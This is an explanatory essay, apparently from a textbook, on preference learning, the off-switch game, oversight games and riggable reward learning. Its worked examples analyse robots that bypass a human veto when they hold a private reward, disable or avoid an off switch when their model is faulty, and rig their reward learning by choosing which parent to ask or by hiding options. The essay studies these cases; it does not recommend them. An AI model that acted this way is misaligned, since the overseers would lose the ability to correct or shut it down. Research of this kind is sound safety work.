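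One remedy is to rescale each person's rewards so that their worst policy is worth 0 and their best is worth 1. The three plans in the table would then total 1, 1.08 and 1, so Y would win. Rescaling treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, even if one person mildly prefers a dish and another is allergic to it.

Alamdari and colleagues use rankings instead. In their version of the Borda count, a policy's score from one person is the share of all possible policies that this person likes less. There are too many policies to list, so they represent each one by how often it takes each action in each state, and measure shares as volumes in that space. They also adapt a veto rule, under which 60% of the people can block a policy if they all prefer more than 40% of the alternatives to it. These methods don't depend on how each person's rewards are scaled, but they can't account for one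 person caring much more than another.

When a known task reward serves as the common unit, Ann has a reason to overstate how many task points she would give up to avoid carrying two glasses at once. If she would really give up 3 points but wants the robot to believe 10, she has to keep carrying glasses one at a time even when carrying two would earn 9 extra points. Her demonstration also affects the shared task, so each time she does this she loses 6 points on balance.

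## The learner's incentives to ask, defer and influence

Ann can mislead a robot because it doesn't know what she wants. The robot can respond to this uncertainty by asking her, leaving decisions to her, or arranging the situation so that her behavior reveals more about what she wants. Whether it does any of these, and whether she benefits, depends on what the robot is maximizing.

### Paying for an answer

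Suppose a robot has to put a mug in one of three places, and its owner is equally likely to prefer any of them. Moving the mug loses 10 points, putting it in the wrong place loses another 100, and the owner loses 20 by answering a question. Guessing loses about 77 points on average, while asking first loses 30. The *value of information* is the amount by which an answer reduces the expected loss, here about 67 before counting the 20 points for the question. The robot should ask whenever this value is more than the owner loses by answering.

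The point values above come from simulations in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, which introduces a planner called COIL. The simulated robot can also ask the human to teach it a skill, for 50, 100 or 200 points, or to do the job, for 80. The decision is harder if the robot can't yet pick up a mug. At 100 points per lesson, a single mug takes 130 points if the robot learns the skill, asks its question and moves the mug. That is more than 80, so the human should do the job and the robot doesn't need to ask its question. With two mugs, the total is 140 points if the robot does the job and 160 if the human does, so both the lesson and the question are worthwhile.

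COIL treats this as a *facility location problem*, the problem of deciding where to open warehouses. A lesson, like a warehouse, has a high initial cost but low costs for each similar job afterward. To decide whether to ask about a preference, COIL estimates the cost of its current plan and of the plan it would make after each possible answer. It asks when the average cost after an answer, plus the cost of asking, is no higher than the current plan's cost.

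The simulated robot had to deliver 15 objects of up to nine kinds. With lessons at 100 points, the averages were:

| Method | Lessons | Preference questions | Jobs left to the human | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 840 |
| Ask whenever unsure of a preference | 4.2 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 893 |
| Choose queries by information gain | 6.9 | 6.9 | 0 | 974 |

The second method asked where objects should go and then left some of them to the human. The third requested lessons about objects that appeared only once. The information-seeking learner's entropy bonus carries a similar risk, because it rewards certainty even when certainty does not change the plan. When lessons cost 50, all three methods had the same total cost, because learning to deliver a single object cost exactly as much as leaving it to the human.

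In the four runs on a real conveyor belt where the robot was able to learn, COIL asked 1.5 preference questions per 20 objects, compared with 14 for the method that asks whenever it is unsure. In a fifth run, the robot could not learn to handle a shiny white mug. COIL then left all the mugs to the human, while the other method kept requesting lessons. A trained program supplied the demonstrations, so the test did not measure how burdened a human teacher would feel. COIL also needs the list of jobs in advance.

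COIL's robot asks questions sparingly because its reward includes the human's effort. A robot that maximized only its own composite reward would not count that effort, so asking questions would not lower its reward, and its best plan would be to leave all the work to the human.

### Leaving the decision to the human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering an action worth U to the human, where the robot doesn't know U. The robot can act immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to maximize the human's payoff.

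A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore earns max(U, 0), which is never less than U and never less than 0. The same is true on average:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. On average, acting immediately earns 2, switching off earns 0, and waiting earns 6. The gain of 4 over acting immediately is the value of the information in the human's decision. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

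The argument assumes that the robot's only objective is to maximize U, that the human knows the sign of U and acts on it, and that waiting does not reduce the payoff. In the example, a delay that reduced the payoff by more than 4 points would make waiting worse than acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also examines how a penalty for sending a message changes the best strategy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the human's decision must be the robot's only source of information about U. Otherwise the robot might disable the switch, learn about U elsewhere and decide for itself.

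The robot can still have an incentive to wait if the human sometimes makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting earns 6 − 10e in the example, which is more than the 2 from acting without permission as long as e is below 40%. This is also how often acting without permission would be a mistake. When the stakes are equal, the robot should wait exactly when the human would make fewer mistakes than it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

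If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is how fast that probability rises with U, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decisions depend on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

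A designer could increase Δ by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In the simulations, the human's payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. A robot with too much uncertainty waited more readily but proposed worse actions, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### A robot with its own reward for acting

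The robot in the off-switch game has no individual reward, but we can construct an example in which it receives r points if the action goes ahead and nothing if the human stops it. The robot then maximizes U + r, where U contains the task reward and the human's individual reward. The human decides whether to stop the action based on U alone.

Acting immediately earns E[U] + r. Waiting earns E[max(U, 0)] + r × P(U > 0), because the robot loses r whenever the human vetoes. The gain from waiting instead of acting is

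P(U < 0) × (average harm when U < 0 − r)

Deferring therefore beats acting only if r is below the average harm in the cases the human would veto. With the same probabilities as before, the threshold is 10:

| r | Act immediately | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | Wait |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | Equal |
| 15 | 17 | 15 | Act |

The threshold does not depend on how likely the harm is. Suppose U is −10 with probability 0.9 and r is 11. Acting earns the robot 3 on average and waiting earns it 2.1, so it acts despite believing that the action has a 90% chance of hurting the human. Making the robot less sure that the action is good prevents this only if it also makes the robot expect greater harm in the cases the human would veto.

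The robot bypasses the human most readily when the human's objections are mild. A robot with an r of 3 would wait if the human's vetoes prevented losses of 10, but not if they concerned the arrangement of the mugs and prevented losses of 1. The problem is worse if the robot ignores the human's individual reward and maximizes only the task reward plus r, because the threshold is then the average loss of task reward in the vetoed cases. If the human objects only because they dislike the robot touching the glasses, that loss is 0, and the robot bypasses them for any positive r.

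r can also be negative, for example because of wear on the gripper. If r is below −10 in the original example, the robot switches itself off, because it would lose more than the human gains, even from an action that the human would allow. A human who doesn't know about the wear may take this for a malfunction.

If the human counts r too, they veto only when U + r is negative. The original inequality then applies to U + r, so the robot never gains by bypassing the human. With an r of 5, waiting still earns 9 and acting earns 7. With an r of 15, U + r is either 25 or 5, so the human never uses the switch and accepts a 40% chance of losing 10 points. This makes sense if r represents a real saving for the team. If r is a leftover training bonus, the human accepts that risk without any real benefit.

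Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, look for conditions that make autonomy safe even when the agent and the human have different rewards. At each step, the agent either plays (acts on its own) or asks, while the human either trusts or oversees. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that if the game is a Markov potential game and deferring is burdensome enough, greater autonomy that benefits the agent cannot harm the human.

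The robot with its own r does not meet the first condition. Suppose U is −10, the robot asks and the human trusts. The human gains 10 by switching to oversight, which stops the action. If the robot then switches to play, its payoff changes by r − 10. The human then goes back to trusting and the robot to asking, which changes neither payoff because the action goes ahead anyway. The changes around this loop add up to r, but in a potential game they must add up to 0, since each one equals a change in the potential and the loop ends where it began. The guarantee therefore does not cover the robot unless r is 0.

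Overman and Bayati treat their conditions as specifications for designers to meet. A designer could meet the potential condition here by giving the robot r even when the human vetoes the action. The robot would then lose nothing from a veto, and waiting would again be at least as good as acting. However, the robot would also gain r by proposing actions that it expected the human to reject.

### When the robot knows more than the human

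Even a robot with no reward of its own can do better by not always waiting. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

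| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
| Human has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best by refusing with version 1.0 and agreeing with version 2.0, and the pair averages 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, it could always wait and the pair would average 2.

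Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if the human has all the information the assistant has. Short of that, giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or letting the two communicate in a limited way can each make the assistant defer less often in the best joint policy.

The opposite failure occurs in Tong's warehouse example, where the robot should ask but doesn't. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is failing, which the floor operator cannot see. Grabbing an item at high speed is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing, and brackets fail 30% of the time. The operator therefore expects +49 on average and would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Since asking reduces the reward by 100, the robot grabs the item without asking, and the stack falls.

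If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when the bracket is failing, the question would warn the operator. Assuming a 50% chance that the operator's preferences justify stopping, this convention would raise the average payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. Over repeated rounds, the operator could also learn from accidents and from the robot's earlier questions.

### Changing what the human reveals

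A learner can also learn without asking, by changing the situation in which the human acts. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies repeated episodes in which the learner and a human share a reward that only the human knows. The learner commits to a policy at the start of each episode. The human sees the policy and chooses a response, from which the learner infers the reward.

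In their maze game, the human drives a cart toward three prizes. The learner doesn't know where the prizes are, but at every step it can unlock two of the four doors around the cart. Each learner policy therefore creates a different maze, and the human's route through it gives the learner different information about where the prizes are.

Changing the environment can reveal how strong a preference is as well as its direction. Suppose the human values three destinations at 0, 2 and 3. If every door is open, the human goes to the one worth 3, which shows only that it is the best. But the learner could arrange a choice between reaching the destination worth 2 for certain and a gamble that leads to the one worth 3 with probability p and to the one worth 0 otherwise. The human takes the gamble only if p is above two thirds, so their choices at different values of p reveal the ratio between the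 values 2 and 3.

The main theorem assumes that the human always responds optimally and that the learner's policies can produce any transition probabilities. Under these assumptions, for every reward, some learner policy prompts a response that determines the reward up to scale and an added constant. Finding this policy may require already knowing the reward, but the learner can use the result to check any guess in a single episode. This avoids the ambiguity of ordinary IRL, but few real robots have so much control over their surroundings.

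The practical algorithm needs less control. It keeps every reward that fits all the human's responses so far, picks one, and commits to the best policy for it. Its average loss per episode shrinks to zero if the human responds optimally, breaks ties at random, and can show through their response that a guessed reward is wrong whenever it leads to a bad joint policy. In the maze and in randomly generated games, the learner did much better than standard IRL, which observed the human's response to only one policy. With simulated humans who made Boltzmann errors, the learner learned more from new environments than from additional observations in the same one.

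### Choosing what to learn

The learner in the maze influences the evidence but not the location of the prizes. The danger is greater if a robot's actions affect which reward it will later try to maximize. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who can ask only one parent for career advice and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. The reward for becoming a banker is easy to earn and worth 10, while the reward for becoming a doctor is worth 1.

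| What the child expects | Effect of choosing a parent | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, but it could be either career | None, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent will independently name either career with equal probability | May change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Determines the career | Riggable |

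A process is *riggable* if the learner's policy can change the average reward function that it expects to learn. In the last row, the child asks the mother to earn 10. If the child loses a point for asking her under either career, it still asks her and earns 9, even though asking the father would have been better for either career taken by itself. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of loss, either as it stands or after some relabeling of its rewards.

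A learner can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the program can choose to swap the goals but not the sides, so that its goal becomes for its opponent to win. The process is unriggable because the goal is still equally likely to be "white wins" or "black wins". But the program gains by swapping, because it can then reach its goal by losing on purpose.

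A learner with a riggable process may also avoid asking. In a grid version of the career example, the learner knew that both parents would say doctor, but its rule gave each career a weight of one half until it asked. Going straight for the banker's money therefore scored 4.9 under this rule, although the true score was −0.1. Acting on what it knew would have scored 0.9.

The safest condition is that the learning process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward depends on facts that the learner can discover but not change. CIRL meets this condition because θ is fixed before play, as long as the robot correctly accounts for its own influence on the evidence. Suppose a dishwasher robot would score more with someone who prefers plates. It could hide the glasses so that the human has to take a plate. If the robot updates correctly, it learns nothing about the human's preference from that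 choice. But if it correctly predicts that the human will take a plate and then updates as though the glasses had been available, it can raise its score by hiding them.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer defines the reward by what the human would have said if the robot had followed some default policy. For example, the robot's goal could be whatever its owner would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the robot on. The robot then gains nothing by writing the message itself. However, designers must settle much more in advance, because a process that people can modify while the robot is running is almost certainly riggable. A fixed θ also doesn't account for people whose tastes change because of what the robot does.

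### A robot with the wrong model

All of these incentives depend on what the robot believes. A robot that is wrongly certain that U is +10 expects no benefit from waiting, and even a small chance of a mistaken veto gives it a reason to bypass the human. Carey argues that people need an off switch most when something in the robot is already wrong, and that this is when the argument for deferring fails.

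In Carey's example of the robot with a sign error, adding an ordinary off switch does not help, because the robot still overrates the risky action and ignores the order to shut down. Hard-coding obedience to that order works better. The human recommends the safe action and orders the robot to shut down if it takes the risky one anyway. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9.

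This protection disappears if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the switch works. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down removes its reason to avoid the switch, but then a working robot also shuts down, and the human gains nothing from it. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but the robot avoids the switch again if doing so brings even a tiny benefit. Giving a reward of r for vetoed actions could fail in the same way.

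Checking the robot's model against the human's behavior catches only some errors. A robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one may predict the human perfectly and then choose the bad one every time. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, together with a small incentive for the robot to keep it.

The pragmatic robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* can at least recover from a lopsided prior. The paper calls a robot corrigible if the human can get it to pursue any goal on its list, which is a weaker requirement than obeying a shutdown order despite a fault. The proof concerns the limit of perfect rationality, and the block-building example shows how much this matters. A robot that initially gives shape A a 20% probability sees the human place a side block. The paper's formulas give these beliefs in A, depending on how rational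 the human is and how rational the human expects an ordinary robot to be:

| Human's β | Ordinary robot's β | Pragmatic robot's belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 5 | 1 | 71% |
| 10 | 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 5 | 33% |

A human who wants shape B gains a slight advantage by starting on top. This advantage shrinks exponentially as the ordinary robot becomes more precise, so the human must be correspondingly more precise to keep the signal clear.

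If the robot had its own reward, it might disobey even a perfect signal. In this game, each correct block earns a point and each wrong block loses one. Once the robot is certain that the human wants A, placing a block on the side completes the shape for a total of 2 points, while placing it on top gives a total of 0. If the robot received more than 2 points of individual reward for placing blocks on top, it would still build the wrong shape.

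### A human who is still finding out

The off-switch argument also assumes that the human knows whether the action is good for them. Chan's tea-or-coffee game drops this assumption. Suppose U is again +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, but it stays the same every day and the human learns it only by trying the action. A rational human who knows these odds allows the first attempt, so the robot still loses nothing by waiting. If the human refuses anything untested, a robot that always waits earns 0 forever, while a robot that acts once and then waits for permission earns an average of 2 on the first day and 6 on every later day.

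Chan's trained robots behaved much the same way. One simulated human initially expected so little of both drinks that they stuck with whichever they tried first. The robot made each drink once before letting this human choose. With a human who accidentally picked the wrong drink 20% of the time, the robot watched two choices before taking over.

Deferring later is therefore still useful, but the robot needs a good model of how the person learns. In a game with four options and 15 rounds, one simulated human earned 8.48 points alone and 9.94 with a robot trained for that kind of human. Another earned 9.19 alone but only 8.99 with a robot trained for a different kind. Most mismatched pairs in Chan's test did at least as well as the human alone, but all the rewards were 0 or 1, so a bad first try did little harm. If a first try could injure someone, a robot that acted before the human agreed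 would be relying on its own estimate of the harm, and people want an off switch because that estimate may be wrong.
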